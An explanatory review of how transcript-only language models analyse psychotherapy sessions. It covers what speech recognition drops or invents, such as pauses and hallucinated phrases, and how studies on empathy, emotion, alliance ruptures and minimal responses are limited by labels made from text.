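# What language models miss when they see only the words of psychotherapy

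## What a therapy session conveys and what a transcript keeps

Psychotherapy treats mental distress through conversation. A patient meets a trained therapist, often once a week for about 50 minutes, and they work on the patient's difficulties using methods that vary by school. A cognitive behavioural therapist concentrates on habits of thought and action, while a psychodynamic therapist attends more to feelings and ways of relating that the patient may not recognise. Therapists of every school rely on both what the patient says and how the patient behaves while saying it.

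Researchers now use large language models, AI systems that process and produce text, to analyse therapy sessions. The models pick out themes, rate the therapist's technique or estimate how the patient is doing. Most work from a transcript, usually one that software has made from a recording. These transcript-only models receive neither sound nor picture, so they have no access to the patient's nonverbal behaviour, which is everything a person conveys apart from the words, through voice, silence, timing, face, gaze, gesture, posture and movement.

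The evidence on how much this matters varies with the type of study. Observational studies find modest links between nonverbal behaviour and the relationship between patient and therapist. Experiments find that words carry most of the information about what a person thinks. Trials find that therapy by written message can work as well as therapy by video.

### The relationship between patient and therapist

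Psychotherapy process research studies what happens within sessions and how it relates to whether patients improve. Some studies don't use recordings. Seizer, Kratzer and colleagues (2026), in *Psychotherapy Process Dynamics and Their Relation to Treatment Success Do Not Differ*, used a questionnaire that 283 psychiatric inpatients filled in every evening, for an average of 81.5 days each. Others analyze sessions turn by turn. Del Giacco, Anguera and Salcuni (2020), in *The Action of Verbal and Non-verbal Communication in the Therapeutic Alliance Construction*, coded 6,232 speaking turns from 20 sessions with seven Italian students who had symptoms of depression.

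Much of this research concerns the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist. It consists of their bond and their agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks meant to achieve them. Process researchers care about the alliance because it predicts outcome. In the earlier work that Del Giacco and colleagues review, the alliance in the first sessions predicted outcome better than the alliance halfway through treatment.

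The alliance strengthens and weakens during treatment. A rupture is a strain or breakdown in it, and a repair is the return to cooperation afterwards. In a confrontation rupture, the patient turns against the therapist or the treatment. A patient might say, "You've asked me that three weeks running, and I can't see how it helps." In a withdrawal rupture, the patient pulls away, often politely. Asked how last week's exercise went, a patient might say "Good, yeah," and start talking about the traffic. The confrontation is clear from the words alone. In the withdrawal example, the words show agreement, and much of the evidence to the contrary may be in a late, toneless answer and a glance at the door. A model that sees only the transcript would therefore probably have more trouble detecting withdrawal than confrontation.

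### The channels of a session

A channel is a route by which information reaches an observer. Words convey more facts than any other channel. For example, a therapist can learn only through words that a patient stopped taking a medicine on Tuesday because a sister advised it.

Vocal cues are the aspects of speech other than words, such as pitch, loudness, pace, pauses, sighs and tone. According to the literature that Del Giacco and colleagues summarise, depressed patients tend to speak slowly and monotonously, with less volume. A therapist who notices a patient's speech slowing from one month to the next has a reason to ask about mood before the patient brings it up.

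Timing and silence can mean different things in different settings. In everyday conversation, a silence after a question or an invitation often comes before a refusal. *How silence contributes to the performance of sincerity in psychotherapy*, a close analysis of nine humanistic therapy sessions, found that patient and therapist instead treated gaps as normal and immediate replies as awkward. A quick answer to a hard question may therefore strike the therapist as unconsidered. Interruptions also differ in meaning, since some help the other person continue and others take over the turn.

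Small sounds such as "um" and "mhm" fall between words and voice. *Improving international medical students' communication skills in psychosomatic care* analysed 78 videos of students in training and counted the two sounds separately, because listeners take "um" as a sign of uncertainty or nervousness and "mhm" mostly as a sign of attention.

Visible behaviour covers facial expression, gaze, gesture, posture and movement. If a patient smiles while describing a humiliation, the therapist can ask about the smile. Therapists can detect bodily states such as heart rate, sweating and muscle tension only through outward signs, such as a flush or shallow breathing. Measuring these states more exactly requires sensors, which researchers use mainly to study nonverbal synchrony, the coordination in time between two people's movements, voices or bodies.

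### From the microphone to the prompt

Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*, describe a fairly typical way of getting therapy sessions into a language model. They wanted the model to diagram each patient's problems and the links between them, using 77 one-hour sessions with six patients, five with generalised anxiety disorder and one with major depression.

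A microphone in the consulting room records the voices but nothing visible. Some of the sessions took place over Webex, a video-call service, so a camera was running as well. The researchers downloaded the automatic captions from these sessions and made no further use of the video.

The next step is automatic speech recognition, which turns sound into written words. For the in-person sessions the team used Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. This step removes pitch, loudness and pace, and also some of the words. Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024), in *CrisperWhisper*, explain that Whisper leaves out many fillers and repetitions and writes an "intended" version of the speech, roughly what the speaker meant to say. That is fine for meeting minutes but a poor fit for clinical work, where hesitations can indicate how hard a person is working to plan a sentence. When Wagner and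 colleagues retrained Whisper to write down everything, their measure of omitted words on a set of recorded meetings fell from 11.8% to 2.3%. The omissions probably come from the training material. *Challenges and Methods in Annotating Natural Speech for Neurolinguistic Research* points out that recognisers learn from a clean written version of language that spontaneous speech does not resemble.

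Transcripts distort pauses for a more technical reason. Whisper does not time individual words, so other software has to work out the timings afterwards. Whisper's vocabulary mostly stores a word together with the space before it, so a silence before a word tends to be counted as part of that word's duration. A pause followed by a word of ordinary length then looks like one slow word.

Software then groups the stretches of sound by voice and labels each with a speaker, a step called diarisation. The transcript format gives every line to one person, so overlapping talk fits badly, and a soft "mhm" during the other person's sentence can easily disappear. A wrong label does more harm, because it can attribute the therapist's suggestion to the patient.

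After that, Ong and colleagues replaced identifying details in the transcripts with placeholders for things like the husband, the home town and the year. This loss is deliberate and necessary. Text is so convenient for this kind of research partly because identifying details can be replaced this way, whereas a voice identifies the speaker throughout a recording.

The last step is the prompt, the text that the model receives. In this study, it contained one utterance, some of the surrounding conversation, instructions and examples. The model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1, ran locally because the material was confidential. It had to decide whether the utterance was clinically relevant and, if so, which of nine categories applied. One category was affect, or how the client feels, which the model had to judge from wording alone. The three therapists whose labels served as the correct answers also worked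 from the transcripts, so agreement between the model and the therapists cannot show what the transcripts left out.

The team checked a 2,000-word sample against the audio and found that Whisper got 99% of the words right and Webex 97%. These figures measure only word accuracy, so a transcript could score 100% without recording a single pause. Some projects avoid automatic recognition. For *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, professional transcribers worked from the original audio of the 1,573 sessions. That guards against recognition errors, but the language model still gets only text.

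### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers can also add words that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. In spring 2023, the researchers ran Whisper on 13,140 short clips from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. About 1.4% of the transcriptions contained phrases or sentences that weren't in the audio. Of these, 38% were harmful in some way, for example because they added violence or made up a relationship or an illness. When one man recalled insisting that nothing was wrong with him, Whisper added a remark about "quite a handicap".

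Ong and colleagues had almost 700 utterances per session. At the comparison group's rate of 1.2%, Whisper would invent about eight passages an hour, although that rate comes from interview clips, not therapy, and Whisper has improved since. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in which Whisper had invented text, and it still did so in 12.

They suspected that pauses were part of the cause, and their data modestly support this. Clips with invented text had no voice for 29% of their length, compared with 26% for the others, and the association held after they adjusted for age, sex, aphasia and other factors. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, describes a plausible mechanism. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model guided by the sound, and when the sound gives it little information, it relies on what usually comes next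 in text.

In a later test, Zolkepli gave 42 clips of nothing but room noise to Whisper's large-v3 version, which people still download about 4.6 million times a month. It wrote words for 61.9% of them. A pause in therapy has speech on both sides, so a closer parallel is the experiment by Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. They inserted a silence at a random point in each utterance, lasting 25%, 50% or 75% of the utterance's length. Errors rose almost in proportion to the silence for Whisper and IBM's Granite models, but hardly at all for Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and Nvidia's Canary-Qwen.

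Recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions from five rival companies' services and concluded that the fault was OpenAI's. However, they tested the rivals only on clips that Whisper had already got wrong, which gives little evidence of where the rivals might fail. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people checked the output of seven recognisers, four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models, on difficult clips from company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. These are not everyday rates, because the team picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Among the most common inventions were "okay", "thank you" and "yeah". These are mostly harmless on an earnings call, but an invented "yeah" after a therapist's suggestion would look like the patient's consent.

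Whisper can also invent whole sentences, as it did in four of the 16 long conversations examined in *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024). In one, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper added a line about a wife "whom I loved so much".

The remedies have drawbacks. One is to put a detector in front of the recogniser that passes on only the stretches with a voice in them. This prevents invented words, but the transcript loses the silences unless the detector also logs the gaps. Another is to train the recogniser to write nothing when nobody speaks. In Zolkepli's comparison, one model trained this way wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it dropped the speech entirely in 58% of clips where a word or phrase was repeated. A patient's "no, no, no" might therefore be missing from the transcript. Zolkepli got a better result by also training on recordings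 of people speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The rate on room noise fell to 2.4%, and the model recovered more genuine speech than before.

### How researchers write down more than the words

Process researchers worked from transcripts long before automatic speech recognition, and they knew what typing left out. In *Protocolo de transcripción para el análisis computarizado del contenido*, Mergenthaler, Gril and colleagues set out rules for transcribing Spanish-language sessions, including that as little information as possible should be lost in going from sound or picture to writing. They estimated that a 50-minute session takes about eight hours to type and four to check, and half as much again if the speech is unclear. They also warned that transcribers can start to feel what the patients describe, especially depression, and should take breaks.

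The most detailed notation in common use is the one Gail Jefferson developed for conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk. Numbers in parentheses give pauses in seconds, and arrows mark a rise or fall in pitch, though Loughborough University's *Basic transcription notation conventions* warns that the arrows are hard to use reliably. Degree signs enclose quiet speech and double parentheses enclose nonverbal activity, according to King's College London's *CA Transcription Symbols*. Researchers who work from video can add separate lines for visible actions, as Clift, Kendrick and colleagues explain in *Jeffersonian Transcription Conventions* (2024).

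Many therapy studies use less detailed transcripts. In *A psychotic dilemma*, for example, the transcripts of group therapy have a bullet point for every three seconds of silence and notes of laughter and fillers. More detail takes more hours, and *Enhancing Description and Interpretation of Qualitative Interviews With People With Intellectual Disabilities* notes that "thick" transcripts, which include gestures and manner of speaking, also leave more to the transcriber's judgement about what to write down. A group in Heidelberg has now published transcription rules specifically for psychotherapy, and *Psychotherapy Transcription Standards* (Dönnhoff, Langhoff and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can build them into AI.

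### One reply in three versions

In an invented example, a therapist asks a patient how things have been at home, and the patient says "I'm fine" after a long pause, in a flat voice, looking away.

| Moment | On the recording (sound and video) | Detailed research transcript | Plain automatic transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The therapist asks how things have been at home. | How have things been at home? | How have things been at home? |
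| Pause | For four seconds the patient does not speak, breathes out audibly and looks down at the floor. | (1.5) (hhh) ((looks at floor)) (2.5) | (no text) |
| Reply | The patient answers quietly, in a flat voice, still looking at the floor. | °um I'm fine° ((flat voice, eyes on floor)) | I'm fine. |

Even in the research transcript, the flat voice has to be described in a plain-English comment, because the arrows mark changes in pitch and the pitch didn't change. The automatic transcript is accurate by the usual standard, with every word except an "um", but someone reading it would think the patient was doing well.

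A therapist in the room would probably doubt the answer, and might ask again or wait. The doubt could be mistaken, since people also look at the floor when they are tired or thinking. If the patient had mentioned ten minutes earlier that nobody at home was speaking, a model with only the transcript could compare that with "I'm fine". But it can't find the contradiction within the reply itself. The patient was speaking to someone who could see and hear, whereas the writer of a typed message knows that the reader will have only the words.

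### Lost for good, or only left out

Software cannot recover information that was never recorded. An audio recording does not show that the patient was looking at the floor, a video call does not show a restless foot outside the frame, and heart rate is lost unless a sensor measured it.

Other information is recorded and then discarded. The flat voice and the four-second pause are in the audio file, and they are lost only when someone turns it into text. Researchers sometimes remove more afterwards. For *Changes in speech reflect changes in psychotic symptom severity*, the first author transcribed interviews by hand, and a script then removed the fillers, the time stamps and everything the interviewer had said. This kind of cleaning is common when the analysis is about vocabulary, but the finished data set doesn't show when the patient spoke or what they were responding to.

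Information that a transcript leaves out can in principle be recovered as long as someone keeps the recording and is allowed to use it, though others often aren't. The Heidelberg group had video of its sessions, but under its ethics board's restrictions it could publish only the rules, the code and the results, so people outside the group cannot study the faces and voices.

Whether an AI system receives the voice depends on how it is built. A cascaded system first transcribes the speech and then reasons over the text, so it "cannot act on the voice by construction" (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, 2026). A native speech model takes in the sound itself, including tone and timing, but the four systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested still acted mostly on the words. Models with direct access to the sound can also invent speech. In one example in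 *HalluAudio* (2026), several were given a clip of white noise and asked what the speaker said, and they supplied a sentence. Given audio of the fictional session, a native speech model would receive the pause, the breath and the flat "I'm fine". The look at the floor would require a camera recording at the time and a multimodal model that takes in video as well as text or sound.

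## Models built on transcripts alone

Researchers build transcript-only models to measure things that people have no time to measure by hand, such as how much empathy a therapist shows or which worries keep coming back. They usually test a model by comparing its output with labels that people gave to the same material. Most of these people also worked from the transcript, which limits what the comparison can show.

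### A diagram of the patient's problems

Ong and colleagues wanted to turn their 77 sessions into networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing how one problem worsens or eases another. A therapist might learn from a network that fear of rejection increases a need for control, and start treatment there. Researchers usually build these networks by having patients answer the same survey many times, at least 100 according to simulation studies, and using software to estimate which answers change together. That is a lot to ask of a patient, and the survey can only find problems it asks about.

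To get human judgements for testing a model, the team had three therapists trained in the treatment method (a licensed psychologist and two doctoral students) label 8,028 of the 52,799 utterances. Each utterance had two raters. The labelled utterances came from a 15-minute stretch near the end of each session, when patients are supposedly most engaged. An utterance counted as relevant if either rater thought it was relevant to understanding or treating the patient, and 3,364 met this criterion.

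In the first stage, the model found over 90% of these utterances. This figure appears to be recall, the share of relevant utterances that the model flagged. A model could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so the figure means little without precision, the share of flagged utterances that were relevant. Adding examples to the prompt raised precision by up to 15%.

The therapists agreed only moderately. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.58 for relevance. Across the nine categories for relevant utterances, it ranged from 0.85 for the patient's sense of self to 0.30 for the sociocultural category, which includes the patient's relationship with the therapist and is therefore the closest to the alliance.

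Next, the model grouped the relevant utterances into themes. This takes some interpretation, since a patient who buries himself in work and one who scrolls through social media for hours may both be distracting themselves from painful feelings. The model did better when it listed the themes first and then assigned utterances to them than when it did both at once. After two rounds of improvements to the prompt, the therapists rated the themes at 2.15 out of 3 for clinical relevance, 2.25 for novelty and 2.22 for usefulness. But they often disagreed, with kappa ranging from 0 to 0.56 across these three questions and others, such as whether a theme was missing.

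Finally, three models (LLaMA 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini) voted on whether one theme in each pair affected the other, in which direction and how strongly. The therapists compared the resulting networks with those from two alternatives, in which a single model voted three times with varied prompts or settings. They preferred the three-model networks in 46% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the question. They agreed fairly well on which network was easiest to read (kappa 0.61) but hardly at all on which gave the most insight into the patient (0.10).

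In the one part of the evaluation that went beyond the transcripts, the team compared the networks from four sessions with records from the original treatment study for two of the six patients. One of the two had reported the steepest improvement of all the patients, and her later networks showed more healthy coping and fewer dense clusters of problems. This is encouraging, but the team set no criterion in advance for a match, and a case description and a diagram of the same patient will nearly always have something in common. Nobody has yet tested whether patients do better when their therapists receive the networks.

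Ong and colleagues write that their networks are "constrained by verbally mediated information and necessarily discount meaningful nonverbal cues", citing Del Giacco and colleagues on the importance of those cues. They give this limitation as a reason to use the networks to support a therapist who was in the room. They also report that the model drew too many links and that removing identifying details removed much of the patients' cultural background.

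### Two thousand hours of empathy and rapport

Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, worked on a much larger scale, using language models to score about 2,000 hours of professionally transcribed therapy with 37 patients. The scores covered the therapist's empathy, the rapport between therapist and patient, how much the patient disclosed and nine emotions. Because the collection contains no audio or video, the researchers considered only qualities that a reader can observe in text, which left out whatever a transcript shows badly.

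To check the scores, 27 university students rated samples of the same text. All were psychology majors or had taken at least two relevant courses, and all were trained to use the rating scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as two sets of ratings become identical.

| Quality | Agreement between model and students | Agreement among students |
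|---|---|---|
| Rapport | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Four components of empathy | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Nine emotions | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.84 |

GPT-4o-mini, which produced the other scores, averaged only 0.61 agreement on emotions and fell below 0.50 on fear, anxiety and depression. Chen and colleagues tried five more models and switched to the best of them for the emotion scores, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 0.74. They chose it using the same samples on which they reported its agreement, so 0.74 is probably slightly too high. With Gemini, agreement was lowest for depression, surprise and fear, which they attribute to the difficulty of judging such states without vocal tone or facial expression.

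They then used the scores to study therapy itself. When a therapist's turn showed more empathy, or asked the patient to say more, the patient disclosed slightly more in the next turn (standardised coefficient 0.086 in both cases). Rapport in the previous session had no detectable relation to disclosure (-0.003). The researchers had expected one, and suggest they didn't find it because their rapport score reflects how the relationship looks to an observer. Patients and observers often see the alliance differently, and the patient's view predicts recovery better. In any study of this kind, a score can therefore agree very well with other observers and still miss what the patient felt.

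Chen and colleagues add that the students were not clinicians and not all of their measures reach 0.75, the usual standard for informing clinical decisions. They recommend using the scores for research, not to guide treatment, until somebody checks them against expert judgement and patients' outcomes.

### Emotions learned from Reddit

Lalk, Targan and colleagues (2025), a group at Osnabrück and Trier, used labels from outside therapy in *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts*. They took about 54,000 Reddit comments that raters had already labelled using 27 emotions plus "neutral", translated them into German by machine, and trained a language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to assign the labels. On comments it had not seen, the model reached a kappa of 0.42. That is modest, but the raters had agreed with one another only at 0.33 to 0.47.

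Lalk and colleagues then ran the model on 553 sessions with 124 patients at a university clinic in Trier. Psychology students had typed the transcripts from recordings and added a few notes on nonverbal behaviour in parentheses. The model estimated the probability of each emotion in each of the patients' 233,648 sentences, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over each session. A second set of algorithms used the averages to predict the patients' questionnaire scores for their symptoms, which they rated before the session, and for the alliance, which they rated after it.

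The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.50 for symptoms and 0.20 for the alliance, so the predictions accounted for 25% of the variance in symptoms and 4% in the alliance. An emotion detector trained on internet comments therefore predicted patients' distress moderately well, but predicted how they felt about the therapy poorly. The alliance correlation is also uncertain. With 553 sessions, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.32.

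The alliance result shows how the labels can go wrong. The most important predictor was "curiosity", and more of it was associated with a worse alliance. When the researchers read the sentences labeled "curiosity", they found that some expressed confusion or irritation, such as "And you're a psychologist, or what?" That might be a sincere question in a Reddit thread, but in a consulting room the speaker's tone of voice would probably make its meaning clear immediately.

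Lalk and colleagues did not test voice or facial expression, but they expect that adding them would improve their classifier. They suggest that some emotions, such as admiration and amusement, show clearly in words, while disappointment and annoyance may come across better in the voice or face.

### Why agreement cannot show what is missing

Suppose a patient makes 100 statements in a session, and in ten of them the voice contradicts the words, as in a flat "I'm fine". If a person reading the transcript and a model both label those ten as contentment, and they also agree on the other 90, their agreement is 100%. Someone who had watched the recording would say that both were wrong ten times. High agreement shows that the model reads a transcript much as people do, but it can't show how much a reader misses.

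Labels made from text would also lower a better model's score. A multimodal model that detected the flat voice would classify those ten statements as distressed, disagree with the labels and score 90%.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues' weaker figures for fear and depression may come from the missing sound, but the categories may also be vague, and people disagree about feelings even when they can hear the patient. To separate these explanations, the same raters would have to judge the same passages again while listening to the recording.

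Researchers at the health company Sword Health met the same limit in *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026). They sorted what therapists do into ten "moves", such as asking, reflecting and teaching a skill. Five licensed psychologists labelled 868 therapist turns from transcripts, and their average agreement was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. An automatic classifier agreed with the psychologists slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.64), which makes it a good substitute for a psychologist reading a transcript.

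In the same study, Baldo and colleagues gave three models the transcript of a real session up to a certain point and had each write the therapist's next turn. The models asked far more questions than the therapists had and rarely explained anything about the patient's condition. The therapists could see and hear the patient, which the researchers acknowledge may explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because giving the models a set of tools corresponding to the ten moves brought them roughly twice as close to the therapists' pattern, still without sound or picture. Clinicians also often disagree about the right next step, so a model's turn that differs from the therapist's isn't necessarily a mistake.

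Evidence from outside the transcript gives a stronger test, and there are several places to get it:

- Patients can report how they felt. A questionnaire after the session would catch the patient who said "fine" and was not, although some patients also understate their distress on paper, and most questionnaires cover a whole session and not a single reply.
- Trained observers can rate the video. They see the glance at the floor, though they still have to infer what it meant.
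- Researchers can follow up and see who improved and who dropped out. This matters most to patients, but it takes months, and many things besides the session affect it.

| Study | Who made the labels | Patients' own reports | Ratings from video | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | Therapists reading the transcripts | Informally, for two patients | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Students reading the transcripts | No | No | No |
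| Lalk and colleagues | Raters reading Reddit comments | Yes, symptoms and alliance | No | No |
| Baldo and colleagues | Psychologists reading the transcripts | No | No | No |

The study by Lalk and colleagues is the strongest here, because their patients knew things that the transcripts did not contain. They also cite an earlier study of 85 transcripts in which automatic scores for positive and negative sentiment correlated with the emotions that patients and therapists reported. But even a correlation of 0.50 with the patient's own score shows only how much the words contain. Researchers have to add the sound and picture and see whether the prediction improves to learn how much the words leave out.

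Primary care provides a partial example of labels from another source. *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 91 recorded visits to doctors. Experts had rated the visits in three-minute slices for 20 qualities, such as the doctor's warmth and the patient's sadness, using a system whose coders usually listen to the recording. The researchers had language models judge the same slices from automatic transcripts. The best model, LLaMA 3.1 with examples in the prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 0.59, where guessing would score 0.50.

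A much smaller text model that the researchers trained on the experts' ratings reached 0.75, also from the words alone, so the transcripts contained a good deal of information that the larger model failed to use. The missing sound therefore doesn't fully explain the larger model's result. Few patients were rated as irritated or sad, which makes the results for those qualities unstable.

### Recognising and repairing a rupture

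A transcript-only model seems likely to handle ruptures badly, at least when the patient withdraws politely. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking with 22 mental health experts, some of them still in clinical training. The researchers wrote 21 short typed conversations between a patient and a chatbot, each containing one or two kinds of rupture from a standard manual for rating sessions. Each expert judged seven of the conversations.

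All three models put every conversation into the right one of six broad categories, and they named the exact type of rupture in 90% to 100% of cases. The experts got the broad category right 73% of the time and the exact type 56% of the time.

The models' advantage may come partly from the study's design, because the researchers wrote the conversations from the manual and put the manual's definitions in the models' prompts. Experts who already knew the rating system picked the right category more often than the other experts (80% against 64%). One conversation was written to show a defensive patient, but all seven experts who read it saw a patient giving minimal replies, which counts as withdrawal and not confrontation. Gemini matched the intended label, but the experts' agreement suggests that the label may be wrong.

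The results also don't show that models can detect withdrawal in speech. Somebody had to express each withdrawal in typed words, so all the clues were in the text. In one conversation, a patient described a fight with her sister as hilarious and added smiley emojis, which served the same purpose as a strained laugh in person. Even so, one expert said that the patient might have meant "funny" sarcastically. Another pointed out that short answers are a warning sign only in someone who normally gives longer ones.

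In their explanations, the models typically quoted a phrase and matched it to a category, while the experts combined clues from several turns and were more willing to say they weren't sure.

The models did less well at repair. The experts rated their suggested replies at an average of 2.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. They liked that the replies acknowledged the patient's complaint, and several said that nothing in them seemed likely to make matters worse. Their main objection was that the models moved too quickly from acknowledging a problem to solving it. They also complained that replies assumed feelings the patient had not mentioned and sounded scripted.

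Lee and colleagues report that the experts used a wider range of repair strategies than the models did, but the models had to choose one strategy per conversation, while the experts could describe several. The ratings also have no human baseline, because nobody rated replies written by human therapists in the same way. The experts also knew they were judging AI, and eight of the 22 held negative views of it.

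Lee and colleagues list tone of voice, facial expression, body language, pacing and silence among their study's limitations, as cues that experts often rely on and that text lacks. Some of the experts said during the study that they missed such cues. But the experts and the models had the same text, so the missing cues cannot explain the gap in repair between them. The gap comes from what the experts and models did with the words, or from how the study compared them.

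### Knowing when to say "mm-hm"

Sometimes a counsellor's best reply is a minimal response, such as "uh-huh", "I see" or "that sounds difficult", which shows that they are listening without taking over the conversation. Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, counted these responses in seven collections of counselling conversations. They made up about 21% of counsellors' turns in the collection of spoken, face-to-face counselling, and 4% and 5% in two collections of typed counselling by people. In the four collections written by language models, the highest figure was about 0.02%.

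Developers train counselling chatbots on such artificial conversations, and the chatbots pick up the same habit. Qi took 883 points in real conversations where the human counsellor had given a minimal response, and asked several models to write the next turn. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response in Chinese or Japanese. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, compared with five for the counsellors. Two chatbots trained on artificial conversations gave minimal responses in less than 1% of cases. Of two trained on real counselling, one gave them in 13% of cases and the other in 83%.

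When Qi told GPT-5.4 to prefer a minimal response while the patient was still talking about feelings or experiences, the rates rose to 97% in Chinese and 82% in Japanese. The model can therefore give minimal responses when told to. Qi concludes that it has trouble judging when to give them, and the results with the ordinary prompt support this. The instructed results don't show good judgement either, because the counsellor had given a minimal response at every test point, so a model that always did the same would have scored 100%.

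In the English results, Llama 3, a fairly small model, gave minimal responses in 95% of cases when instructed to. Qi suggests that the transcripts helped because they marked unfinished sentences with a hyphen. A listener can tell from pitch and rhythm that a speaker means to go on. The transcriber's hyphens preserved some of this information, and the model could apparently use it.

Qi also had two language models grade the replies for quality, using published criteria. GPT-5.4's long replies in Chinese scored 2.23 out of 2.25, while the human counsellors' real replies scored 0.46. A developer who relied on such grades would train a chatbot to interrupt clients with long replies.

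Most of the limitations Qi lists concern who judged the replies rather than the lack of sound. No counselling experts or patients rated the replies, the collections differ in their counsellors as well as their medium, and the test covered only single moments. It is unknown whether more minimal responses would improve a whole session, and Qi notes that too many could annoy people.

### The case for using transcripts anyway

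People who work with transcripts have good reasons for it, the most obvious being scale. The 27 students who helped Chen and colleagues each spent 15 to 17 hours rating. Together they spent more than 400 hours to cover samples of 50 to 450 items for each quality. Nobody would have analysed all 243,407 utterances in the collection without automatic scoring.

Researchers also use transcripts because they are available. Chen and colleagues used a library collection that offers transcripts but no recordings, and many clinics now produce transcripts routinely because they use software to write their notes. The pipeline that Ong and colleagues built needs only a recording made with the patient's consent, which is far less work than 100 surveys.

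Privacy is another reason to use text. Bedmutha and colleagues argue that transcripts protect patients better than raw audio does, and they ran all their models on their own machines. Chen and colleagues could send their transcripts to commercial models partly because the publisher had already removed the personal details. But a detailed life story can still identify a person after the names are removed.

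There is also evidence that words alone convey much of what experts rate. Before they tried language models, Bedmutha and colleagues tried to predict experts' ratings of doctor's visits from vocal cues and turn-taking, and could model only four of the qualities rated. In a later study, some of the same researchers used the words of visits from the same collection and could predict 17. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two studies used different methods, but it counts against the view that warmth or respect must be mainly in the voice.

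How much it matters that labels were made from transcripts also depends on what is being labeled. Self-disclosure, as Chen and colleagues define it, happens in words, so a reader of the transcript has nearly everything needed to judge it. The same is true of whether a therapist asked a question or set homework. If the transcript is accurate, agreement with a careful reader is a reasonable test for these labels. It is a much weaker test for sadness, rapport or whether a "yes" was reluctant, which are often what a therapist most wants to know.

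## Session recordings coded by observers

Researchers have to go back to the recording to find out what a transcript leaves out. Process researchers have done this for decades by training observers, called coders, to listen to or watch a session and sort each moment into one of a fixed set of categories, such as an emotional voice, a helpful interruption or a raised eyebrow.

### Seven students and one therapist

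Del Giacco and colleagues coded sessions with seven patients who had gone to a university psychotherapy service in Padua with low self-esteem, insecurity and trouble in relationships. The patients scored high on two questionnaires about depression, but the researchers excluded anyone who had a psychiatric diagnosis, took antidepressants or had been in therapy before. One therapist, a woman with 15 years' experience, saw all seven for weekly psychodynamic therapy. The team analysed the first three sessions with each patient, apart from one recording that broke off after ten minutes.

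The only equipment in the room was an MP3 recorder. Coders divided each session into speaking turns and gave each turn up to five codes, one from each of these lists:

| List | Coded from | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the words | Transcript | 6 | Question, assertion, agreement |
| Purpose of the words | Transcript | 8 | Exploring, informing, acknowledging |
| Voice | Audio | 8 | Emotional, "connected", declarative |
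| Interruption | Audio | 11 | Offering help, changing the topic |
| Alliance | Transcript | 31 | Cooperation on goals, avoiding a feeling |

To code the voice, observers listened to each turn and tried to ignore the words. They called a voice "connected" if the speaker seemed to be working something out while staying in touch with the listener. They counted an interruption as cooperative if it helped the speaker along. For example, one patient was saying that she had made something up and got as far as "an ex" when the therapist supplied "an excuse?"

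Four trained judges independently coded two of the sessions to check that the categories were usable. Their agreement was 94% on the first four lists, and their kappa was 0.79 on the alliance, so people with a manual and some training can describe the same voice in much the same way.

### Which behaviour follows which

The researchers then used lag sequential analysis, which tests whether one behaviour follows another more often than expected by chance. The analysis starts from one behaviour, such as a therapist's question, and counts what happens a fixed number of steps before or after it. That number is the lag, so lag +1 is the next step and lag -1 is the previous one.

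Suppose a therapist takes 1,000 turns and the patient replies to each. The therapist asks a question in 250 of the turns, and the patient talks about a recent event in 300 of the replies. If questions made no difference, 30% of the 250 questions, or 75, would get a reply about a recent event. Suppose 110 do, which is 35 more. The analysis divides this excess by the typical variation due to chance, here √(75 × 0.75 × 0.70), or about 6.3. (The 0.75 is the share of turns that aren't questions, and the 0.70 is the share of replies that aren't about a recent event.) The result, called an adjusted residual or Z, is about 5.6. Chance alone keeps Z between -1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so a Z of 5.6 indicates that the patient talks about recent events more often after questions than after other turns.

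Del Giacco and colleagues examined sequences up to ten steps forward and back. After the therapist asked a question, patients talked cooperatively about their experiences much more often than chance would predict (Z of 9.6 at the next step). When she spoke in a connected voice, patients were more likely over the next few steps to talk about their experiences, the goals of therapy and their feelings about it. When patients' voices were emotional, she was more likely to address their feelings. Patients tended to tell more of their story after her cooperative interruptions, and she tended to explain more about the purpose of the therapy after theirs.

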